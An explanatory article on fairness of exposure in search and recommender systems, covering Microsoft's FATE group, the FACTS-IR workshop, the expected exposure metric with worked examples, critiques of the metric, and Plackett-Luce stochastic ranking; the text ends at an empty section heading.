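# Fairness and Exposure in Search and Recommendation: Research from Microsoft's FATE Group

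## Fairness in ranked results and the researchers who studied it

An information access system, such as a search engine or recommender, selects items from a collection and ranks them for a user. Job sites, online shops, news feeds and music services all depend on such systems. People give most of their attention to the top of a list, so the order affects who gets read, hired or heard. In the late 2010s, some researchers in information retrieval, the branch of computer science that studies search and ranking, began asking how a system could divide that attention fairly among the people behind the items. Several of them worked at Microsoft Research in Montréal.

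When a student searches a library of scientific papers, two results may answer the question equally well. These papers have the same relevance, which means how well an item meets the user's need (assessors record it as a yes or no, or as a grade). One must still be listed first, and it gets more exposure, which is the attention an item can expect because of its position in the ranking. Researchers measure exposure with a browsing model, a formula for the probability that a user looks at each position. One common formula gives the first position a value of 1 and the second 0.63, so the second paper gets 37% less exposure than an equally relevant one. Its authors therefore receive less attention for their work. They are the paper's providers, as a musician is the provider of a song and a seller the provider of a product.

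This hardly matters for a single search, but a system that uses deterministic ranking returns the same order every time someone enters the same query. Over ten thousand searches, the second paper is ranked lower every time, perhaps only because of an alphabetical tie-break. Stochastic ranking draws the order at random from a probability distribution for each search. If the two papers are equally likely to come first, each averages (1 + 0.63)/2, or about 0.82, and no student gets a worse list.

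Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, give an example that is harder than an exact tie. Six people apply for a software job. Relevance is the share of employers who would find an applicant suitable, which is 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 for the three men and 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75 for the three women. The Probability Ranking Principle, a rule from the 1970s, puts items in descending order of their probability of relevance, so all three men rank above all three women. If exposure at position *j* is 1/log₂(1 + *j*), the men average 0.71 and the women 0.39. Singh and Joachims give the shortfall as 30%, which appears to be the difference between the two averages in percentage points; proportionally, the women get about 45% less exposure. Either way, a gap of 0.03 in average relevance leads to a far larger gap in the chance of an interview.

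The principle rests on a solid argument. As long as attention falls with rank, sorting by probability of relevance gives users the most useful list, whatever the browsing model. Singh and Joachims accept the mathematics but question the goal of serving only the user. They argue that this goal made sense for books in a library but makes less sense when the items are people or their livelihoods. They propose maximising the benefit to the user under a constraint on exposure, such as requiring that two groups receive equal exposure or exposure in proportion to their relevance. No fixed order of the six applicants gives the two groups equal exposure. Even with one man at the top and the other two at the bottom, the men's average exposure is 0.58 and the women's is 0.52. A stochastic ranking can close the gap, and it also makes the best solution quick to compute.

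They acknowledge in a footnote, but do not address, the possibility that the men's small lead in relevance itself comes from a few employers who are biased against women. The method takes the relevance figures as given, so any prejudice in them carries over into the ranking. The same is true of every later measure that ties exposure to relevance.

In the same year, Asia Biega, Krishna Gummadi and Gerhard Weikum independently arrived at a similar rule. Their paper, *Equity of Attention*, studies amortised fairness, meaning fairness over a sequence of rankings instead of within one. A paper can rank second today and first tomorrow, as long as the attention it receives over many queries matches its relevance. As Singh and Joachims point out, this is a form of individual fairness, which requires a system to treat similar items or people similarly. Group fairness requires it to treat groups, such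 as men and women or authors from richer and poorer countries, comparably in total. The constraints in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* cover both, because an individual can be treated as a group of one.

### The FATE group in Montréal

Biega later moved to Montréal, where Microsoft was building a team to study such questions. On 22 June 2018 Microsoft Research announced that Fernando Diaz, previously director of research at Spotify, was joining its lab there to lead a new group on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics (FATE). According to the announcement, Diaz had founded the company's original FATE group in New York with Kate Crawford and Hanna Wallach. In the same announcement, Microsoft Research said Luke Stark would join as a postdoctoral researcher that summer, after fellowships at Dartmouth College and Harvard.

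Diaz held his Microsoft post from June 2018 to July 2020 and started a research post at Google in September 2020, according to his CV of 12 March 2026 (Diaz, 2026). He has also been an associate professor at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh since 2023, and he lists both jobs as current.

Biega says in an undated profile at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Germany, where she leads a group on responsible computing, that she was a postdoctoral researcher in the Montréal group. She appears to have moved to the institute by early 2021, since her website lists it as her employer and announces talks for that spring.

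Bhaskar Mitra came from Microsoft's product side. Mitra's CV, dated 26 June 2025, lists work at Microsoft from 2006, in Canada from 2018, including research on fairness inside the Bing search engine. An older IVADO profile page places the Bing job in the Montréal research lab. Mitra moved to Microsoft Research proper in 2022 and left in 2025; the CV lists no later employer. As of April 2026, Mitra identifies simply as an "information retrieval researcher" on a personal website.

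The group also worked on topics other than exposure. An undated description by Microsoft Research lists projects on responsible text generation, on toxicity and addiction, and on harms in systems with several kinds of stakeholder, along with close collaboration with Bing, Office and Xbox. Ranking belongs to the work on systems with several kinds of stakeholder. In 2020 Diaz, Mitra and Biega, with Michael Ekstrand of Boise State University and Ben Carterette, published the expected exposure metric, which scores a system on the average attention it gives each item.

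### The FACTS-IR workshop

Ekstrand had helped to run a workshop on these subjects, FACTS-IR, the year before. It took place in Paris on 25 July 2019 at SIGIR, the main annual conference on information retrieval. Ekstrand organised it with Alexandra Olteanu of Microsoft Research, Jean Garcia-Gathright of Spotify and Maarten de Rijke of the University of Amsterdam. The website of FACTS-IR (2019) lists Diaz on the programme committee, which reviews submissions, but he was not an organiser. Biega is among the 32 authors and participants on the workshop's report, but Diaz is not. The Microsoft Research catalogue entry for the report omits her because it credits only the four organisers, who edited it.

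*FACTS-IR*, by Olteanu, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues, stands for fairness, accountability, confidentiality, transparency and safety in information retrieval, and the paper gives a working definition of each term. A fair system avoids discrimination across people and communities. An accountable one can justify its results and offers some redress. Confidentiality concerns secrets, which a system can leak because it keeps extensive logs of what users do. A transparent system can explain why it returned its results and lets outsiders check that it behaves as expected. A safe system resists manipulation and keeps harmful content away from users.

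Speakers presented in the morning. After lunch the participants split into seven groups of three to six people, based on a vote among 14 proposed sub-topics. Two of the groups worked on fairness. Each group drafted a research agenda by answering the same six questions, including what the main obstacles were and whom the work would affect. The groups had ninety minutes and a short wrap-up, so the report is better read as an organised list of open problems than as a set of findings.

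The group on definitions held that no single meaning of fairness would be enough. Before an election, it may be fair to give every political party an equal chance to present its programme. With scientific information, it may be fair always to put the most up-to-date version of a theory first. In an online shop, interests also conflict, because customers want the best product at the lowest price, the shop wants the highest margin, and each producer wants to outsell the others. Anyone designing a measure of fairness has to decide how to handle such conflicts. The group expected many measures to appear, so it called for ways to evaluate them and for test collections (standard sets of queries, documents and relevance grades on which researchers compare systems) drawn from real uses. The Fair Ranking track at TREC, a long-running series of shared evaluations, began to supply such collections the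 same year.

The other fairness group looked at how to build a fair system. Olteanu and colleagues distinguish three places to intervene: the training data, the model, and the model's output. Commercial systems complicate the choice because they chain many models together, and a later model may undo a correction made in an earlier one. The group also worried that developers train ranking models on clicks. Users can click only on what an earlier system showed them, so an unfair ranking biases the data used to train the next one. Exploration, which means showing some items whose value is still uncertain, would produce better data but give current users somewhat worse results.

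### Fairness to whom, and of what kind

*Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2022), by Ekstrand, Anubrata Das, Robin Burke and Diaz, gave these questions a book-length treatment three years later. It lists Diaz's affiliation as Mila, the Quebec AI institute, not Microsoft. Ekstrand and Das had taken part in FACTS-IR, and Biega appears in the acknowledgements.

In their monograph, Ekstrand and colleagues trace the history of exposure back beyond the papers of 2018. They go back to Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, who warned in 1996 that computer systems could carry social biases, and to Lucas Introna and Nissenbaum, who examined the politics of search engines in 2000. By 2002, Abbe Mowshowitz and Akira Kawaguchi had a metric for how far a search engine departs from an ideal exposure of content. In 2008, Leif Azzopardi and Vishwa Vinay studied how unevenly retrieval systems make documents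 findable. Work on popularity bias, the tendency of recommenders to favour what is already popular, is part of the same history.

Much of this older work used "bias" for two things that the monograph separates. Ekstrand and colleagues use "bias" for a systematic departure from some target, which is a fact about a system or its data, and "fairness" for a moral or legal judgement. A bias can be harmless, and a designer may introduce one on purpose to offset another. For example, a system that ranks small record labels higher than their predicted relevance warrants is biased in this sense, but whether it is unfair is a separate question.

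The monograph distinguishes three groups that a ranking can treat unfairly: consumers, who use the system; providers, who supply the items; and subjects, the people the content is about. A ranking can be fair to one group and unfair to another. In an image search for "CEO", an example from Singh and Joachims, the searcher is the consumer, the photographers are the providers, and the executives are the subjects. If women make up a much smaller share of the results than of actual CEOs, women in business have grounds for complaint even if every photographer got a fair share of views.

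In job search, one of the monograph's running examples, people's roles depend on who is searching. When someone looks for work, the job-seeker is the consumer and the employer is the provider of the advertisement. When a recruiter searches for candidates on the same site, the candidates become the ranked items. Ekstrand and colleagues therefore ask whether job-seekers see a fair set of openings, whether they get a fair chance to appear when recruiters search, whether minority-owned businesses have their vacancies shown to qualified people, and whether any score the site calculates for how well a person fits a job systematically underrates some groups. A company could treat people fairly in one of these respects but not in another, and laws in many countries cover several of them.

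Another distinction is between individual and group fairness, and each has a known weakness. Individual fairness needs a standard for who counts as similar, and Singh and Joachims observe that people seldom agree on one. Relevance grades partly solve this problem in ranking research, because two papers with the same grade for a query can be treated as similar for that query. Group fairness needs no such standard, but group totals can hide harm to subgroups. The monograph cites the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who in 1989 discussed Black women whose employers denied them promotions that Black men and white women received. A check by race alone or by sex alone could miss this harm entirely. Crenshaw's point about combined characteristics is known as intersectionality.

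Most research on algorithmic fairness developed around classification, where a model sorts cases into categories, such as loan applicants who will or will not repay. A common test of fairness is whether the model makes errors at the same rate for each group. Several features of ranking make such tests hard to apply.

A search engine cannot put two equally good papers first, whereas a lender can approve two equally good applicants. Moving one item up a ranking means moving another down. The positions also differ enormously in value, so the number of items from each group on the page is a poor measure of the attention each group gets. Relevance also depends on the user. A song can rightly come first for one listener and fiftieth for another, which makes it hard to tell a fair difference from an unfair one. Olteanu and colleagues likewise observe that what counts as personalisation in one setting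 may be unequal access to opportunity in another.

Ekstrand and colleagues note that records of past use are among the best evidence of relevance, but are also the evidence that the system's earlier decisions distort most. An item near the top collects clicks, the clicks raise its estimated relevance, and the higher estimate keeps it near the top. A ranking that looks proportional to relevance may therefore be proportional to past luck. However, a system that answers the same query thousands of times can compensate in later rankings for an imbalance in earlier ones, and *Equity of Attention* relies on this.

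The field's emphasis on relevance also has a philosophical basis. The monograph borrows four concepts of fairness from the economist Hervé Moulin: prior rights, compensation for disadvantage, reward for contribution, and fitness, which means that resources should go where they do the most good. Search engines have traditionally followed fitness, which makes the six-applicant ranking fair because it serves employers best. Someone who sees exposure as an opportunity that applicants compete for, and so values reward or compensation, will find a 45% penalty for a 0.03 difference plainly unfair. More data will not settle this disagreement about what fairness means. The monograph treats fairness as one family of objectives among several, to be weighed against usefulness to the searcher and the operator's business.

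Ekstrand and colleagues want researchers to identify a specific harm to specific people before choosing a metric. For the job site, this means first deciding whether the concern is candidates in recruiters' results or openings in candidates' feeds, with help from people who know employment law and the sociology of hiring. They warn against assuming that a fix for one kind of discrimination will work for another. Sexism and anti-Black racism both fall under group fairness, but they have different histories and mechanisms, so a method that reduced one must be tested again on the other. They also ask researchers to be open about shortcuts such as treating gender as binary or examining one attribute at a time. They acknowledge as a limitation that all four of them work in North America and that the monograph relies on American ideas of discrimination.

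Some studies of fair ranking guess people's gender from their names or profile pictures. The monograph bluntly advises against this because the guesses are error-prone and take from people the right to say who they are. However, FACTS-IR participants had already complained that researchers often have no record of the sensitive attributes they need, and without a record or a guess, nobody can calculate how much exposure each group received. Measuring individual fairness requires only the relevance grades and the rankings.

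## Expected exposure: what it measures and how it is calculated

In *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020) based the expected exposure metric on a principle they call equal expected exposure. Items equally relevant to an information need should receive equal exposure on average over repeated rankings for the same query. This principle adds to the older rule that more relevant items should rank above less relevant ones.

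If two items are equally relevant, any fixed ranking violates the principle of equal expected exposure, because it gives one of them more exposure every time. Meritocratic fairness is a weaker standard that only requires that a less qualified candidate never has a better chance than a more qualified one. A system can meet that standard while always favouring the same one of two equally qualified candidates, so an early lead in popularity can keep growing.

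*Equity of Attention* also ties exposure to relevance, but it adds both up over many queries. Diaz and colleagues warn that a system could then make up for an item's lost exposure on one query by showing it for another where it isn't relevant. For example, if a paper keeps coming second for "malaria vaccine", the system could compensate by showing it to people searching for mosquito nets. They therefore measure expected exposure separately for each query. However, this average can be hypothetical. If only one person ever enters a query, two equally good papers may have the same chance of coming first, but one of them will still come second.

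### Calculating the loss

The calculation starts by assigning an exposure to each rank. Diaz and colleagues mainly use the browsing model behind rank-biased precision (RBP), a measure of search quality from 2008. The model assumes that after each result, the user continues to the next with probability γ, called patience, and otherwise stops. Ranks are counted from 0, so an item at rank *r* has exposure γʳ. If γ is 0.5, the first four ranks have exposures of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. For a stochastic ranking, an item's expected exposure is the average of these values, weighted by how often the item lands on each rank.

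The second step is to set a target. Suppose that *m* of the *n* items are relevant. An ideal ranker would know which ones, and would choose at random among the *m*!(*n* − *m*)! orders that put them all first. Each relevant item would then occupy each of the top *m* ranks equally often, so its target exposure is the average over those ranks:

(1 + γ + … + γᵐ⁻¹) / *m* = (1 − γᵐ) / (*m*(1 − γ))

The irrelevant items share the exposure of the remaining ranks. In a large collection, that leaves each of them with almost nothing.

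The last step compares the two. If *e* is an item's expected exposure and *t* its target, the expected exposure loss sums the squared differences over all items:

EE-L = Σ(*e* − *t*)² = Σ*e*² − 2Σ*et* + Σ*t*²

The first term, Σ*e*², is the disparity, EE-D. It grows as exposure concentrates on a few items, regardless of their relevance. The second term, 2Σ*et*, is the exposure relevance, EE-R. It grows as more exposure goes to items with high target exposure. The third term is constant for each query because the target doesn't depend on the ranker.

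With four items, two of them relevant, and γ at 0.5, each relevant item has a target exposure of (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, and each irrelevant item has a target of (0.25 + 0.125)/2 = 0.1875. The constant, which is the sum of the four squared targets, is 1.195.

| Ranker | EE-D (lower is better) | EE-R (higher is better) | EE-L (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, relevant items first | 1.328 | 2.391 | 0.133 |
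| Shuffled within each relevance level | 1.195 | 2.391 | 0 |
| All four shuffled | 0.879 | 1.758 | 0.316 |
| Fixed order, relevant items last | 1.328 | 1.125 | 1.398 |

Shuffling all four items gives the lowest disparity, but its loss is more than twice that of the fixed correct order because it moves exposure from the relevant items to the irrelevant ones. The two fixed orders have the same disparity, although one is the best possible fixed list and the other the worst. Low disparity alone therefore does not indicate fairness. EE-R alone is no better a guide, because it is the same in the first and second rows. For the same reason, an engineer who tunes a search engine to RBP has no incentive to start shuffling, whereas one who minimises the loss also gets the best possible RBP.

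Many stochastic rankers have a setting that controls how much they shuffle. Diaz and colleagues vary this setting, plot EE-R against EE-D, and use the area under the curve, EE-AUC, to summarise how much relevance a ranker keeps across levels of disparity.

The method also works with other browsing models. In the model behind expected reciprocal rank, users may stop because a relevant item has satisfied them, so each relevant item reduces the exposure of everything below it. With graded relevance, the ideal ranker sorts items by grade and shuffles them within each grade. An item's target exposure is then the average exposure of the ranks that its grade occupies.

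### Groups of authors, topics and users

For group fairness, Diaz and colleagues add up the exposure of each group's items and apply the same squared-error formula to the totals. The target depends on the definition of fairness, and they show how to reproduce three constraints from Singh and Joachims. Under demographic parity, every group has the same target, or one that matches its share of the population. Under disparate treatment, a group's target is proportional to the total relevance of its items. Disparate impact also uses a target based on relevance but counts only the exposure of relevant items.

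Raj and Ekstrand (2020), in *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics*, object to two of these names. As they understand the terms, the exposure a system gives to providers is an impact, not a treatment, so they rename the two ratios "exposed utility" and "realized utility".

The choice of target can change which ranker has the lower loss. Suppose that authors from richer countries wrote both relevant papers in the four-item example, and authors from poorer countries wrote both irrelevant ones. The ideal ranker gives the two groups exposures of 1.5 and 0.375. Under demographic parity, each group's target is 0.9375, so the ideal ranker has a loss of 0.633 and shuffling all four papers has a loss of 0. Under disparate treatment, scaled to the same total exposure, the targets are 1.875 and 0, so the ideal ranker has a loss of 0.281 and shuffling has a loss of 1.758. The organisers of the TREC Fair Ranking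 track also had to choose a target, and their metric in the *Overview of the TREC 2020 Fair Ranking Track* (2021) is the square root of the group loss.

The groups can also be topics. Someone who searches for "mercury" may want the planet or the metal, and diversity metrics reward a list that serves both. Intent-aware metrics, a common kind, score the list once for each meaning, counting only the documents about that meaning as relevant, and take a weighted average. Diaz and colleagues show that if the weights match how common each meaning is among the relevant documents, the intent-aware version of RBP is proportional to the relevance term of the disparate-impact loss, but has no disparity term. Designers of diversity metrics often add a separate factor to make sure that every subtopic appears. Diaz and colleagues believe, but do not prove, that disparity has the same effect.

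All these versions group the items and leave the users as individuals. Wu, Mitra and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation*, group the users as well. Diaz was a co-author. They define six measures, which they illustrate with a job site:

| Measure | Users | Items | Example of unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| II-F | Individuals | Individuals | A candidate rarely sees a job that suits them |
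| IG-F | Individuals | Groups | A candidate sees only low-paid jobs |
| GI-F | Groups | Individuals | Qualified women rarely see a particular job |
| GG-F | Groups | Groups | Women see mostly low-paid jobs |
| AI-F | Everyone | Individuals | Hardly anyone sees a particular job |
| AG-F | Everyone | Groups | Hardly anyone sees jobs at Black-owned businesses |

II-F is the original loss, averaged over all users and items. The other five start from the same gaps between actual and target exposure but average them within each group before squaring, so too much exposure for one member can cancel out too little for another. An II-F of 0 therefore guarantees 0 on the other five, but a group score can be 0 even when exposure for individuals is off target.

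Wu and colleagues use a small example to show why II-F is not enough. Two men and two women are all suited to the same four jobs, two well paid and two badly paid. The site shows one job at a time, so each candidate should see each job a quarter of the time. One system shows the men only the well-paid jobs and the women only the badly paid ones. Another shows each candidate one job of each kind, and the two men together see all four jobs, as do the two women. If each candidate sees their two jobs equally often, their exposure to every job differs from the target by 0.25 in both systems, so II-F is 0.0625 in both. GG-F is 0.0625 for the first system and 0 for the second.

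The same divergence appeared on real data. Wu and colleagues took 15 film recommenders, ran each at seven levels of randomness on ratings from about 6,000 users, and ranked the resulting systems by each measure. The II-F ranking typically correlated weakly with the rankings from the other five measures. A site that checks only II-F could therefore miss the kind of segregation in the job example.

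Wu and colleagues also redefined disparity as the distance from random exposure. A completely random ranker gives a large group more exposure than a small one because the large group has more items, and the original EE-D would count this as inequality. For individual items, the new definition does not change the order of systems. In the four-item example, it subtracts 0.879 from every EE-D, which brings the full shuffle to 0.

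### Problems with the metric

A loss of 0 means that every item gets its target exposure, so items with the same grade get equal exposure. This is individual fairness, where items count as similar if they have the same grade. A loss above 0 is harder to interpret because it is a single total. Diaz and colleagues acknowledge that a fair ranker and an unfair one can have similar losses.

In the four-item example, the loss alone does not show whether a ranker gives equally relevant papers equal exposure. Shuffling all the items has a loss of 0.316 and gives each relevant paper an exposure of 0.469. Another ranker always puts the same relevant paper first, and three times out of four it puts an irrelevant paper ahead of the other relevant one. Its loss is 0.320, but it gives the first relevant paper an exposure of 1 and the other 0.3125.

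The target also inherits any flaw in the relevance grades. Diaz and colleagues warn that if items from an under-represented group tend to get lower grades, the ideal ranker under-exposes that group, and a system that copies it still has a loss of 0. They suggest using a different target in such cases.

The loss also depends on how finely assessors grade relevance. Singh and Joachims's six job applicants had relevance values from 0.80 to 0.75. If each value counts as its own grade, there are no ties to shuffle, and the fixed order with all three men on top has a loss of 0. If assessors round all six values to one grade, every applicant has the same target exposure. The metric handles exact ties, but it can still allow small differences in relevance to cause large differences in exposure.

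A target proportional to relevance would treat near-ties more evenly. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) uses EE-L with such a target, but a ranking cannot always reach it. In the four-item example, the relevant papers would each have a target exposure of 0.9375, but two items can average at most 0.75, so even the best ranker has a loss of 0.141. Two studies that both report EE-L may have used different targets, so their results may not measure the same thing.

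The loss also depends on the browsing model. If γ falls from 0.5 to 0.1, so that only one user in ten looks at the second result, the fixed correct order has a loss of 0.405 and shuffling all four items has a loss of 0.296. Shuffling now has the lower loss, whereas the fixed order did at γ = 0.5. This is because almost all the exposure is now at the top, and the fixed order gives nearly all of it to one of the two relevant items. Some lists may not fit any standard browsing model. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* treats a ranking's exposure as unknown if the ranking contains an outlier, an item that stands out from the rest.

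Raj and Ekstrand have twice compared the metric with alternatives, though Ekstrand helped to devise it, so the comparisons are not independent. In *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics*, they applied several group metrics to four book recommenders and to search systems from the TREC track. The metrics ranked the systems in substantially different orders, and pairs of metrics that agreed on one dataset often disagreed on another. They still recommended EE-L and EE-R for judging whether exposure follows relevance, and EE-D for demographic parity, for the practical reasons that the formulas allow more than two groups, partial membership of a group and a choice of target. Ratio-based metrics can become infinite when a group has no relevant items.

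The second comparison, *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Results* (Raj and Ekstrand, 2022), added a sensitivity analysis. The metrics again disagreed frequently, and EE-L was one of the two that changed most when the browsing model changed. Raj and Ekstrand kept their recommendations, but this sensitivity makes a score hard to use unless the evaluator also reports the browsing model and its settings.

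More critical work has come from the University of Copenhagen. In *Can We Trust Recommender System Fairness Evaluation*, Rampisela, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2024) tested II-F and other measures that combine fairness with relevance on four recommenders and four datasets, with and without a step to make the results fairer. II-F ranked the systems much as ordinary relevance measures did. On two datasets it correlated weakly with measures of how evenly exposure was spread, and on the other two the correlation was clearly negative. They concluded that II-F does not align with fairness.

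Part of this finding follows from the arithmetic. The recommenders appear to have given each user one fixed list of ten items. Every such list has the same EE-D, because the same ten exposures always have the same sum of squares, so only EE-R can differ between systems. II-F therefore effectively measures relevance when lists are fixed. The finding is a good reason not to use II-F on fixed lists, but it does not apply to the stochastic rankings for which Diaz and colleagues designed the metric.

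Rampisela and colleagues also found that II-F scores clustered close to 0. On a dataset of Amazon beauty products, all eight versions of the recommenders scored 0.006. In an artificial test with 10,000 items, they first gave 1,000 users the same ten items, which were irrelevant to all but one user, then gradually replaced them with relevant ones. II-F stayed below 0.0015 throughout, so even the worst lists looked almost perfectly fair. This is probably because II-F averages over all items, and nearly all of the 10,000 are neither relevant nor on the list, so each contributes a gap of about 0. The original EE-L is a sum, so it does not shrink in this way.

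Rampisela's doctoral thesis, *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026), shows that II-F often cannot reach the ends of its nominal range from 0 to 1. With two users, three items and lists of two, the worst possible score is 0.88 and the best is 0.007. The best score is above 0 because, when γ is 0.8, two relevant items in a fixed order get exposures of 1 and 0.8, while the target for each is 0.9. Reversing the order in a second round brings the score to 0, but three rounds cannot do so because they cannot be split equally between the two orders.

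Rampisela proposes rescaling each user's score relative to the best and worst values a single list can reach. This makes scores for fixed lists easier to interpret, but it gives a perfect score of 0 to a fixed list with the relevant items on top, even though the original metric was meant to penalise such lists.

The thesis also raises the problem of incomplete relevance judgements. The target depends on how many relevant items exist, including those the system never showed, and in most datasets nobody has judged them all. Evaluators usually count unjudged items as irrelevant. With γ at 0.5, two known relevant items have a target of 0.75 each, but if two more relevant items have not been judged, the correct target for each of the four is 0.469. Where judgements are sparse, Raj and Ekstrand suggest using the measure from *Equity of Attention* instead, because it relies on the system's own relevance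 estimates. However, a system with poor estimates can then score well by following them.

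## Randomised rankings: how they are produced, tested and trained

Diaz and colleagues needed stochastic rankers to test their metric, but in 2020 few existed outside research on systems that learn from clicks, so they made their own by shuffling the lists that ordinary rankers produce. Wu and colleagues trace the idea of randomised ranking to a 2005 proposal by Sandeep Pandey and others. Later researchers often used it to collect user feedback that was less biased towards what the system already favoured.

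### Two ways to shuffle a ranking

Plackett-Luce sampling fills the list from the top down. The original ranker has already given each item a score, and an item's chance of coming first is its share of the total. The sampler draws the first item, removes it, rescales the other chances so that they add up to 1, draws the second item, and continues until none remain. Raising every score *y* to a power α controls the randomness:

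*p*(item) = *y*ᵅ / Σ*y*ᵅ

When α is 0, every order is equally likely. As α grows, the sampler returns the original order more and more often. Suppose that a ranker gives the four papers from the earlier example scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, with the two relevant papers on top. The first paper's chance of staying first is 25% when α is 0, 40% when it is 1 and 72% when it is 4. With γ at 0.5, the measures change as follows:

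| Setting | EE-D (lower is better) | EE-R (higher is better) | EE-L (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 (fully random) | 0.879 | 1.758 | 0.316 |
| α = 1 | 0.940 | 2.003 | 0.132 |
| α = 2 | 1.041 | 2.165 | 0.071 |
| α = 4 | 1.175 | 2.310 | 0.060 |
| Fixed order | 1.328 | 2.391 | 0.133 |

Of these settings, α = 4 has the lowest loss, less than half that of the fixed order. The loss stays above 0 because the ranker scores the two relevant papers differently, which gives them exposures of 0.86 and 0.57 instead of 0.75 each. If the ranker gave both relevant papers the same score and both irrelevant papers the same lower score, the loss would approach 0 as α grew.

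Rank transposition ignores the scores and repeatedly swaps the items at two randomly chosen positions. A swap can move the top result to 100th place as easily as to second. The number of swaps depends on a restart probability θ and averages (1 − θ)/θ, so a θ of 0.5 gives one swap on average and a θ of 0.1 gives nine. Shuffling 100 items thoroughly takes more than 200 swaps. Diaz and colleagues included this method because they expected it to do worse, and a useful metric should detect the difference.

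### Testing the metric

EE-AUC is the area under the disparity-relevance curve, and a larger area is better. To calculate it, Diaz and colleagues vary α or θ so that the rankings go from fully random to fixed, and they scale disparity from 0 to 1. At the random end, relevance is close to 0 because relevant documents are rare in a large collection and get almost none of the exposure. At the fixed end, the ranking is the original list.

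For search, they used 440 runs from the TREC 2004 Robust track, where a run is one system's results for all 249 queries. For recommendation, they trained two standard recommenders on MovieLens 25M, which contains 25 million film ratings by about 163,000 people. They set γ to 0.5, shuffled the top 100 items of each list and sampled 50 rankings per query, which they found was enough for the averages to settle.

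Plackett-Luce sampling outperformed rank transposition at every level of disparity, for both films and documents. As expected, EE-R correlated almost perfectly (*r* = 0.99) with the average RBP of the sampled rankings. The evidence for EE-D is weaker. Diaz and colleagues found a correlation of 0.47 between EE-D and generalised entropy, a measure of inequality that they calculated over the relevant documents only. They take this as a sign that EE-D detects unequal exposure among relevant documents, even though irrelevant ones far outnumber them.

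They then asked whether a conventional metric would have been enough. They randomly assigned half of the 440 runs to each shuffling method and ordered the runs by RBP. Among runs shuffled by the same method, this order agreed closely with the order by EE-AUC, with a Kendall's tau of 0.89 (1 means identical orders). However, they calculated RBP on the original lists, before shuffling, so it could not distinguish Plackett-Luce runs from transposition runs. A tougher comparison would have used the average RBP of the shuffled lists at a fixed level of disparity. Given the correlation of 0.99, that would probably have distinguished the two methods as well, but it would have required a measure of disparity.

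### Training a ranker for expected exposure

Shuffling works only as well as the scores behind it, so Diaz and colleagues also trained a neural network directly on expected exposure. The difficulty is that networks learn from gradients, which indicate how a small change in a score would change the loss. A small change usually leaves the order as it was, so the gradient is 0. Their procedure gets around this in five steps:

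1. The network scores every document for a query.
2. The program adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each score and sorts. The result has the same probabilities as Plackett-Luce sampling with the exponentials of the scores as weights, but takes only one sort.
3. It calculates a smooth rank for each document. Every rival adds a number between 0 and 1 to the document's rank: close to 1 if the rival is far ahead, 0.5 if they are level, and close to 0 if it is far behind. The program uses true ranks to calculate exposure and smooth ranks only for the gradients.
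4. It converts ranks to exposures with the browsing model, repeats the draw with new noise, and averages the exposures over 20 rankings.
5. It adjusts the network to reduce the loss λΣ*e*² − (1 − λ)Σ*et*, where *e* is a document's expected exposure and *t* its target.

The weight λ sets the balance between low disparity and high relevance, with higher values pushing the network towards more even exposure. At λ = 1/3, the formula is one third of the original EE-L, ignoring the constant term.

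The training data was MSLR-WEB10k, a public set of ten thousand queries with relevance grades on a five-point scale. The two baselines were networks of the same design trained on conventional objectives. The pointwise baseline learned to predict each document's grade, and the pairwise baseline learned which of two documents should rank higher. Diaz and colleagues randomised both with Plackett-Luce sampling. For demographic parity, they trained another network whose loss used the disparity of groups instead of the disparity of single documents.

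| Training goal | EE-AUC for expected exposure | EE-AUC for demographic parity |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 0.229 | 0.112 |
| Pairwise | 0.229 | 0.108 |
| Expected exposure | 0.238 | 0.141 |
| Demographic parity | not reported | 0.178 |

The gain on expected exposure is statistically significant but only 3.9%, so an engineer who already has a good ranker can get most of the benefit by adding Plackett-Luce sampling. Diaz and colleagues expected the pairwise network to do worse than the pointwise one because its scores do not correspond to grades, but the two performed equally well.

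The gain on demographic parity is much larger, at 59% over the pointwise network. However, the "demographic" groups were documents sorted into three bands by PageRank, a score for web pages based on the links between them. The experiment is evidence that training can even out exposure across labelled groups of documents, but its data did not include anyone's gender, race or country.

### Faster training

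Later researchers looked for ways to train Plackett-Luce rankers without smooth ranks. Harrie Oosterhuis's PL-Rank algorithms estimate the gradient from sampled rankings, using formulas specific to this kind of ranker. *Computationally Efficient Optimization of Plackett-Luce Ranking Models for Relevance and Fairness* (2021) introduced the first version. Oosterhuis's *Learning-to-Rank at the Speed of Sampling* (2022) reduced the computation to about that needed to sort the items. *Estimating the Hessian Matrix of Ranking Objectives for Stochastic Learning to Rank* (2024) extended the approach to gradient-boosted trees, another common type of ranking model.

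Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues (2026) found a drawback to this speed in *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank*. They ran PL-Rank for far longer than the 40 passes through the data in the 2021 tests, and its results deteriorated badly within 250 passes. They blame rounding errors, which their use of 32-bit numbers instead of the original 64-bit ones probably made worse.

Their replacement first estimates each document's exposure, and standard software computes the rest, so a developer can train for any smooth function of exposure with a few lines of code. EE-L is one such function, but they did not test it. The new method needed about 2,500 passes, compared with about 7,500 for other stable methods. Sampling more than 100 rankings per query did not help further. In the larger of the two improvements they report, the method scored 0.4815 on a standard measure of ranking quality,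 compared with 0.4557 for PL-Rank and 0.4788 for the best simpler method. For fairness goals, it did no better than a simpler method once both used 100 samples.

These figures need rechecking. While preparing the final version, Oosterhuis and colleagues found that their gradient formula did not account for the possibility that a document is left out of the ten-item list. They published a correction but had no time to repeat the experiments.

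### Effects on users

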